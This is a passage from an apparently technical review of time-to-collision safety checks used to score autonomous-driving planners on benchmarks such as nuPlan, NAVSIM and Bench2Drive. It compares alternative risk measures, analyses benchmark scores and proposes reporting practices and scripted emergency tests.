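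The same prediction makes the model a poor safety check. If it predicts that the other driver will wait, it forecasts no collision, and the ego vehicle passes at full speed. The danger is that a driver might misjudge a 2-second gap. Mertens and colleagues first train their driver model in a simulation that, when cars crash, heavily penalises the one that should have given way, and then on recordings of normal traffic. This is reasonable for predicting traffic flow, their main purpose, but the model learns very little about drivers who fail to give way. It also leaves out reaction times and hidden road users.

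A planner trained with such a model could learn to force its way into gaps because the other vehicles always brake. An evaluator can limit this by scoring the predicted braking of other vehicles as well as any overlap. This works only if the model includes a reaction delay. Without one, the merge described earlier, 5.5 metres ahead of a faster car, seems to require only gentle braking.

Wu and colleagues built a network that takes a candidate path for the ego vehicle and makes a probabilistic prediction of several paths the surrounding vehicles might follow in response. It can represent both a driver who brakes and one who does not. But the less likely response matters most for safety and has the fewest examples in the recordings.

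### The case for the simple forecast

Over one second, a richer forecast can improve only slightly on constant speed. If a car speeds up or brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the constant-speed forecast is wrong by $t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, which is 1 metre after one second, 9 after three and 64 after eight if the change lasts that long. Harder braking produces a larger error, which can matter when one car follows another closely. Otherwise, the main reason to use a richer forecast is to look further ahead.

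Looking further ahead with the constant-speed forecast causes more false alarms. With a two-second threshold, a car that stops 2 metres behind a queue fails the check if it brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared, which nearly every driver does. The one-second check avoids most of these false alarms by ignoring dangers that are further away.

Constant velocity can also be a strong forecast for longer periods. Schöller and colleagues reported in 2020 that it predicted pedestrians' paths over nearly five seconds better than the leading neural networks of the time. Most people in their recordings kept walking in roughly the same direction. But average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a forecast handles the few pedestrians who suddenly turn into the road, whom a safety check most needs to predict.

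More accurate prediction does not always improve driving either. In 2023, Tran Phong and colleagues found that a predictor's accuracy on recorded traffic was a poor guide to how well a planner drove with it. The other cars in a recording respond to the original driver rather than to the planner, as they would on the road. A slow predictor also leaves the planner less time to react.

RaSc shows a similar mismatch. Fan and colleagues varied how far ahead the network predicted TTC. Its typical error was smallest, at 0.40 seconds, when it predicted half a second ahead, but it drove better when it predicted one second ahead, with an error of 0.52 seconds. When it predicted two seconds ahead, the error rose to 0.65 seconds and the driving score fell from 86 to 82. The planner in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also drove worse when it looked too far ahead.

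A simple forecast is also easier to inspect. If a planner fails the constant-speed check, a developer can work out why from the positions, headings and speeds of two vehicles. If it fails because a network gave a waiting car a 12 per cent chance of pulling out, the developer has to find out whether that estimate was right, and the data may not contain enough similar cases to check it.

A score based on a learned forecast depends on where the forecast's training data came from. Mertens and colleagues trained their model on about an hour of usable traffic from a single junction in Aachen, and left out scenes with crossing pedestrians. A model like that might misjudge drivers in Boston or Singapore, where some of nuPlan's recordings were made. Retraining it on more data would change the scores of planners that had not changed, so old and new results would not be comparable.

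A planner can also learn to exploit a learned forecast. If the network wrongly predicted that cars of a certain size always give way, the planner could learn to cut in front of them. The error might go unnoticed, because the same network would be used to judge the maneuver and would rate it as safe. The constant-speed check also has exploitable weaknesses, such as not flagging close following at equal speeds, but anyone can derive those from the formula and test for them separately.

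The computing time of a richer forecast matters much more during training than afterwards. The 50-millisecond forecast would lengthen CaRL's training by more than a day, but it could grade a finished planner on 1,118 nuPlan simulations in a little over two hours on a single processor core, because that requires only about 168,000 checks. Evaluators could therefore keep the constant-speed check in the reward and grade the finished drives with a richer forecast, which the planner would have had no chance to exploit during training.

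### Which dangers each replacement catches

No replacement catches every danger that the constant-speed check misses. In the table, "weighted paths" means a forecast with several possible paths and a probability threshold low enough to include unlikely ones.

| Missed danger | Acceleration | Weighted paths | Worst TTC, 1 s threshold | RSS | Response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following closely at equal speed | only once the leader brakes | if sudden braking is among the paths | only at very short gaps | yes | only if it includes sudden braking |
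| Stopping distance longer than the horizon | no | only with a longer horizon | no | yes | only with a longer horizon |
| Pedestrian about to step out | only after the first movement | yes, if the forecast uses signs of intent | yes, but also flags those who stay put | depends on the assumed behaviour | may assume the pedestrian waits |
| Car waiting to turn across the path | only after it pulls out | yes, with a longer horizon | yes, but often too late to stop, and also flags cars that wait | only after it pulls out | may assume the car waits |
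| Road user hidden from view | no | only if the forecast adds possible hidden road users | no | yes, through a rule on limited visibility | no |
| Merge that forces another driver to brake hard | no | if a late reaction is among the paths | yes, if it counts cars behind | yes | yes, if it includes reaction time and scores the braking |
| Severity of the crash | no | no | no | no | no |

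## Whether a good score predicts safe driving

A direct test of whether TTC scores predict safety would compare the real-road crash rates of planners with different scores. Crashes are too rare for this to be practical, so the evidence is indirect. Some researchers test danger measures against known crashes and near-crashes. Others check whether planners that do well on one benchmark also do well on another.

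### Warning of real crashes

In *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025), Jiao, Calvert and colleagues tested a measure of collision risk on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. They reconstructed these events from SHRP2, a US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving.

The generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) rates an encounter as risky if two road users are much closer than is normal for their situation, without forecasting a collision. A neural network learns what distances are normal from public recordings of ordinary traffic and needs no examples of crashes. The description of each situation includes the road users' speeds and can also include the weather, the lighting and the road surface.

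Write $s$ for the distance between two road users, $X$ for the situation, and $P(S>s\mid X)$ for the share of normal encounters in that situation with a larger distance. The score is

$$
M = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln P(S>s\mid X)}\right).
$$

The fraction in brackets is the number of normal encounters an observer would have to watch to have an even chance of seeing a closer one. At a typical distance, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. A score of 3 means about 1,000 encounters.

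This kind of score can detect close following, which TTC misses. Suppose cars at 15 metres per second normally leave a gap of about 22 metres, and the logarithm of the gap follows a normal distribution, as Jiao and colleagues assume. If the standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.4, a car following at 5 metres is closer than all but about one in 9,400 cars. Its score is 3.8, but its TTC is infinite if both cars drive at the same speed.

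The simplest version of GSSM, which used only the road users' current motion, had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of dangerous events that get a warning. The median warning came 2.6 seconds ahead. According to Jiao and colleagues, GSSM gave consistently more accurate and earlier warnings than existing measures in rear-end, merging and crossing conflicts.

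A one-second TTC check can't warn that early. If two cars are on a collision course and neither changes speed, the check flags the collision at most one second before impact. A longer threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. GSSM can use information the check ignores, such as the road surface and the motion over the previous second, which were among the strongest influences on its risk estimates.

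Precision depends on how common danger is in the test data. In everyday traffic, where safe moments far outnumber dangerous ones, a larger share of GSSM's warnings would be false. The measure also uses human habits as its standard of safety, so it could flag an automated car for an unusual but safe manoeuvre. Jiao and colleagues tested it on human drivers and did not use it to grade planners.

### The last chance to escape

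A warning before a crash is useful only if there is still time to act on it. *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, an Enhanced Safety of Vehicles (ESV) conference paper by Yan, Feng and colleagues, proposes a way to check whether there is. A program replays a logged trip, taking the other vehicles' later movements from the log. At each moment, it searches for any combination of steering, braking and accelerating that would keep the ego vehicle from hitting them. If there is none, the collision has become unavoidable. A good danger measure should give a warning no later than that moment.

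This standard counts swerving as well as braking. A car approaching a stopped one at 15 metres per second fails a one-second check when it is 15 metres away, which is too close to brake in time because it needs 18.8 metres to stop. But if its tyres can provide 6 metres per second squared of acceleration, it can move 2 metres sideways in about 0.8 seconds while travelling only 12 metres forward, so it can still avoid the collision if the next lane is free.

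Yan and colleagues compared three measures:

- TTC, calculated only for the vehicle ahead in the same lane, with an alarm below one second.
- The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, which forecasts the other vehicles at constant speed and heading for two seconds and looks for the ego vehicle's best escape. It raises the alarm if that escape needs more than 8 metres per second squared.
- The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), which assumes that the other vehicle tries to cause a collision while the ego vehicle does its best to avoid one. It raises the alarm if they would still collide within a second.

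| Scenario | Outcome | TTC | PEGASUS | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle overtakes another | no crash | no alarm | no alarm | false alarm |
| Another vehicle cuts in | crash | missed | missed | alarm in time |
| Both vehicles move into the same lane | crash | missed | missed | missed |

TTC missed the cut-in because the other vehicle was not yet in the ego vehicle's lane. It missed the second crash because the vehicle ahead was moving faster than the ego vehicle. The checks in CaRL, nuPlan and NAVSIM compare boxes in two dimensions, so they might have caught either crash.

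The PEGASUS result is more relevant to these checks because the metric uses the same constant-velocity forecast as nuPlan. The metric missed the cut-in because the other driver moved over more sharply than forecast. nuPlan's check could still have flagged the same scene, because it doesn't consider whether the ego vehicle could escape.

MPrISM made errors partly because it treats vehicles as circles. In the overtaking scenario, the circles touched although the actual rectangles did not. In the last scenario, the rectangles overlapped in the forecast, but the centres were too far apart for MPrISM to count a collision.

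The study used simulated trajectories with only one other vehicle in each scenario, so it shows how each measure can fail but not how often. Yan and colleagues recommend running the same comparison on many logged trips and counting the missed dangers and false alarms.

### From NAVSIM to Bench2Drive

Another approach is to compare planners across benchmarks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for 15 planners and found complete NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores for eight. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 short routes and 44 types of interactive scenario. Like the CARLA test used to evaluate CaRL, it gives a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

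They ranked the eight planners by each NAVSIM measure and compared the order with the ranking by driving score.

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| Total (PDM score) | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| TTC | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.45 |

NAVSIM's total score predicted driving score much better than the older measure, which is how far a planned path strays from the human driver's. For seven planners with published path errors, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, which was not statistically significant.

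The rank correlation of 0.59 for TTC is very uncertain. With eight planners, it would have to be above about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. It also depends heavily on individual planners. Recalculating it from the published scores gives 0.79 without SafeDrive and 0.38 without UniAD.

SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for TTC, collisions and staying on the road, but it came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to cautious driving, which they say led to penalties for slowness. There are two reasons in their paper to doubt this. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. They also write that the scoring protocol behind the Bench2Drive results reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score.

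Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler total that multiplies the scores for collisions, drivable area and progress, and leaves out TTC and comfort. It ranked the planners as accurately as the full PDM score, with the same correlation of 0.90. One reason is that the eight planners' TTC scores are close together, between 92.9 and 97.2. They note that TTC could become more informative if future planners differ more in how much room they leave.

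The eight planners also differ in their sensors, network designs and possibly training data, any of which could affect both scores. Most of the Bench2Drive results come from a single run, and repeating a run with a different random seed can change the driving score by about 5 points, which is about the gap between SafeDrive and WoTE, the next planner down.

Even a perfect correlation with the driving score would not show that TTC predicts safety, because the score also rewards progress along the route. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a planner that crashes once but finishes the route gets 60 points, while one that gets stuck halfway without hitting anything gets only 50. Wang and colleagues did not compare TTC with the number of Bench2Drive collisions alone, which would have been a more direct test.

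### TTC and collisions in nuPlan

nuPlan reports both TTC and at-fault collisions for the same drives. Jaeger and colleagues ran eleven planners, counting different versions separately, on the same 1,118 simulations. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Planner | Collisions, non-reactive | TTC, non-reactive | Collisions, reactive | TTC, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | 69.1 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 66.4 |
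| GC-PGP | 85.0 | 79.3 | 83.9 | 79.4 |
| PlanCNN | 87.7 | 82.4 | 87.9 | 83.2 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 88.6 | 78.9 | 89.2 | 81.6 |
| PlanTF | 94.2 | 89.0 | 95.2 | 90.6 |
| PLUTO, network only | 95.8 | 92.5 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | 95.9 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 88.2 |
| CaRL, additive reward | 97.2 | 93.5 | 97.1 | 93.3 |
| CaRL, multiplicative reward | 97.4 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 92.3 |
| PLUTO with PDM-Closed's scoring | 97.9 | 94.4 | 97.1 | 94.1 |
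| PDM-Closed | 98.1 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 93.8 |

In non-reactive traffic, the rank correlation between the TTC score and the collision score is 0.89. The TTC score therefore separates bad planners from good ones, but the collision score does too. The two scores also correlate partly because a drive that ends in an at-fault collision will usually have failed the TTC check just before.

Among the best planners, the relation between TTC and collision scores disappears. Four planners score above 97 for collisions in non-reactive traffic, and the rank correlation between their TTC and collision scores is zero. PDM-Closed has the best collision score but only the third-best TTC score, so choosing by TTC would not have picked the planner with the fewest crashes. Four planners are too few to prove that there is no relation.

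CaRL's two versions show the same problem. The additive version, which also had twice as much training, scored higher on TTC in both kinds of traffic, but its collision scores were almost the same as the other version's.

The collision scores are also too noisy to show whether a better TTC score means safer driving. In non-reactive traffic, the TTC gain means that about 73 simulations failed the TTC check instead of 89, a fall of 18 per cent. If at-fault collisions had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 24 instead of 30, and the collision score would have risen by half a point. With 1,118 simulations, chance alone often produces differences that large. To detect such an improvement reliably, an evaluator would need about 16,000 independent simulations of each version.

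### The human driver's score

In non-reactive traffic, an ego vehicle that exactly retraces the human driver's recorded path scores 96.8 for TTC, so a planner at 93.5 is about 3 points below the human.

Part of that gap can come from the simulator's controller. Most nuPlan planners output a trajectory, and the standard controller follows it imperfectly. When Jaeger and colleagues gave this controller the human's path, the TTC score dropped to 94.3. A more accurate but slower controller brought it back to 96.5. Changing the controller therefore moved the human's score by more than 2 points, more than CaRL gained between its two versions. The standard controller's errors also explain how PLUTO with PDM-Closed's scoring, at 94.4, could narrowly beat the human's path under that controller.

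CaRL sends steering and acceleration commands straight to the simulated vehicle, so it doesn't use this controller. A comparison between CaRL and a planner that outputs trajectories is therefore partly a comparison of their control methods.

The human driver's exact path scores 80.8 for TTC when replayed in reactive traffic. Nine of the eleven planner versions score higher, including the simple Intelligent Driver Model, one of the weakest planners in the table. These higher scores don't show that the planners drive more safely than the human did, because the replayed car, unlike a planner, can't respond to the simulated drivers. PDM-Closed, for example, gets nearly the same TTC score in reactive and non-reactive traffic.

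The human's reactive score is therefore useless as a target for planners, though it does indicate how much the simulated actors change the scene.

### Scenes that NAVSIM leaves out

NAVSIM's TTC scores also depend on which scenes the benchmark keeps. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which a car that held its speed and heading scored more than 80 out of 100, because these needed no real decision. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored less than 80, because these low scores often came from faulty bounding boxes or an oversized outline of the ego vehicle.

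| TTC score on the training data | All scenes | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 97.9 | 100 |
| Constant-velocity car | 88.8 | 47.8 |

The second rule removes every scene in which the human failed the TTC check, so the human's perfect score results from this selection. Human drivers also pass the check in every scene of the test set.

Some of the removed failures were surely errors in the data, but others may have been real close calls. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the human driver brakes hard. If a straight-line projection at the car's current speed reaches the pedestrian within 0.9 seconds, the driver fails the check and the scene is removed from the benchmark, so planners are not tested on this kind of emergency.

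Removing the easy scenes makes the test more demanding. The constant-velocity car failed the check in about 11 per cent of scenes before the filtering and 52 per cent afterwards. But the filtering also removes many scenes in which the right decision is to carry on, and a planner that brakes for no reason would have lost progress there.

Because of both rules, NAVSIM contains fewer easy scenes than everyday driving does, and no scenes in which the human driver failed the check. A NAVSIM score of 96 therefore doesn't mean that a planner would have a close call in 4 per cent of everyday driving situations.

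### Harder scenes and current scores

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) looked for scenes that current planners still handle poorly. They sorted NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes by how well a strong planner, Hydra-MDP, had done on them, and compared the scenes with official US descriptions of situations that lead to crashes. The resulting set, navsafe, contains 229 scenes in ten categories, including roundabouts, unprotected left turns and bad weather.

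The paper also introduces a planner called Centaur, which adjusts Hydra-MDP's network while driving to make it less uncertain about which direction to take.

| | PDM score, full test set | PDM score, navsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP | 90.3 | 56.5 |
| Centaur | 92.6 | 74.1 |
| Human driver | 94.8 | 94.7 |

Centaur scores 2 points below the human on the full test set but more than 20 points below on navsafe. Planners do badly in a small group of scenes, which the high average on the full set doesn't show.

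The difference between the two planners is less certain. Sima and colleagues used Hydra-MDP's own results to find difficult scenes, which puts Hydra-MDP at a disadvantage. Its reported total of 56.5 also looks too high, because its published category scores average only 48 or 49, depending on whether larger categories count for more. Centaur's category scores average 69 to 72, again below its reported total. Some categories contain very few scenes. Centaur beat Hydra-MDP by 76.5 to 32.6 in the seven roundabout scenes, but did worse, with 59.3 against 71.6, in the eleven scenes that required yielding, for example to pedestrians.

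Sima and colleagues report only total scores for navsafe, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from TTC. Their results on the full test set do show how easily a planner can raise its TTC score. They added a fallback to Hydra-MDP that replaces its plan with one of 20 stock trajectories whenever its estimated uncertainty is too high. With one method of measuring uncertainty, the TTC score rose from 93.9 to 99.1, mainly because the car hardly moved, and the progress score fell from 86.5 to 13.2.

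TTC scores no longer separate the leading planners on the standard test set. *ActWorld-JEPA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for many recent planners. The six highest PDM scores range from 91.7 to 94.1, but the TTC scores of those six planners all lie between 96.1 and 96.3. AutoVLA has the highest TTC score in the list, 98.0, but its PDM score is only 89.1 because it makes less progress and leaves the drivable area more often.

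Retraining a planner can change its TTC score by more than the difference between these leaders. Sima and colleagues trained Centaur three times, and its TTC scores had a standard deviation of 1.06 points, about five times the range of the top six. Song and colleagues used overall test-set results to adjust the last stage of their planner, which may have raised its score slightly.

The leaders still fail the check in nearly 4 per cent of the test scenes, or about 450 to 475, and the human passed all of them. For comparison, a network that receives only the car's own speed and acceleration and a navigation command, with no information about other actors, scores 84.0.

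NAVSIM's second version separates planners better on its hard set of scenes, especially in the synthetic follow-up scenes. The table gives the TTC scores of four planners, whose versions may differ between columns.

| | Standard test set | Hard set, real scenes | Hard set, synthetic follow-up scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 95.4 | 95.1 | 75.6 |
| DiffusionDrive | 97.3 | 93.1 | 78.8 |
| DriveSuprim | 96.6 | 99.1 | 86.0 |
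| DriveFuture | 98.4 | 99.8 | 88.8 |

The planners' scores span 3 points on the standard set, nearly 7 in the hard set's real scenes and 13 in its synthetic ones. Some of the drop in the synthetic scenes may have little to do with danger, because the human filter can't discount any failures there and the planners have to work from artificial camera images. But the larger differences in scores make these scenes more useful for comparing planners.

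### What to report beside the pass rate

An evaluator can make TTC results far more informative by publishing the distribution of the smallest TTC in each drive. Suppose two planners each complete 1,000 nuPlan simulations:

| Smallest TTC | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 s | 60 | 60 |
| 0.95 to 1.5 s | 240 | 50 |
| 1.5 to 3 s | 300 | 290 |
| Above 3 s | 400 | 600 |

Both planners score 94, but planner A comes within 1.5 seconds of a forecast collision almost three times as often. The evaluator should also report the 15th percentile of the TTC values in each encounter, as St-Aubin and colleagues recommend.

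Pass rates at several thresholds give the same information in a form that is easier to compare. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, planner A would score 70 and planner B 89. nuPlan already calculates TTC up to 3 seconds ahead, so thresholds up to 3 seconds need no new simulations. If the evaluator also varies the forecast's horizon, it should be at least as long as the longest threshold. If two planners swap rank between thresholds, the evaluator should report that and avoid naming a winner on TTC alone. Choosing the thresholds before seeing the results prevents the evaluator from picking the one that most favors a particular planner.

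Evaluators should report the human replay score next to the planner's, using the same scenes and controller. In non-reactive traffic, the human score gives a rough idea of how many failures to expect from competent driving, and in reactive traffic it shows how far the simulated actors depart from the recording. For NAVSIM, evaluators should also give the human score before filtering, because the score after filtering is 100 by design. Results from several training runs would help readers judge whether a difference of a point or less is meaningful.

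Recorded traffic contains few emergencies, so the evaluator also needs scripted tests of the dangers that a constant-speed forecast misses. In a braking test, the ego vehicle follows another car at 15 metres per second until that car brakes, gently in some runs and at 8 metres per second squared in others. The evaluator records any collision and the gap before the braking starts. These records will reveal a planner that follows too closely, even if its TTC was infinite until the other car braked.

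A cut-in test can use the United Nations formula to set the difficulty. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives a TTC of 1.18 seconds, so the test could include cut-ins at 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. In some of the hardest runs, a collision may be unavoidable. The search Yan and colleagues use to find unavoidable collisions can identify these runs, so that the planner doesn't lose points for them.

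In a crossing test, a car waits to turn across the ego vehicle's lane and pulls out when the ego vehicle is 20, 30 or 40 metres away. A pedestrian can step off the kerb at the same distances. Each run needs a matching one in which the other road user stays put, because a planner could otherwise pass by stopping for everyone who might move. The scripted actors should not brake to avoid a collision, because that would hide the planner's mistakes.

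A planner should be tested on types of emergency it was not trained on. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on the same seven types of emergency that appear in its CARLA test, although on different, automatically generated routes. Its CARLA score is therefore little evidence of how it handles other types. An evaluator could leave some types of emergency out of training and report the results on those separately, with the impact speed for every collision.
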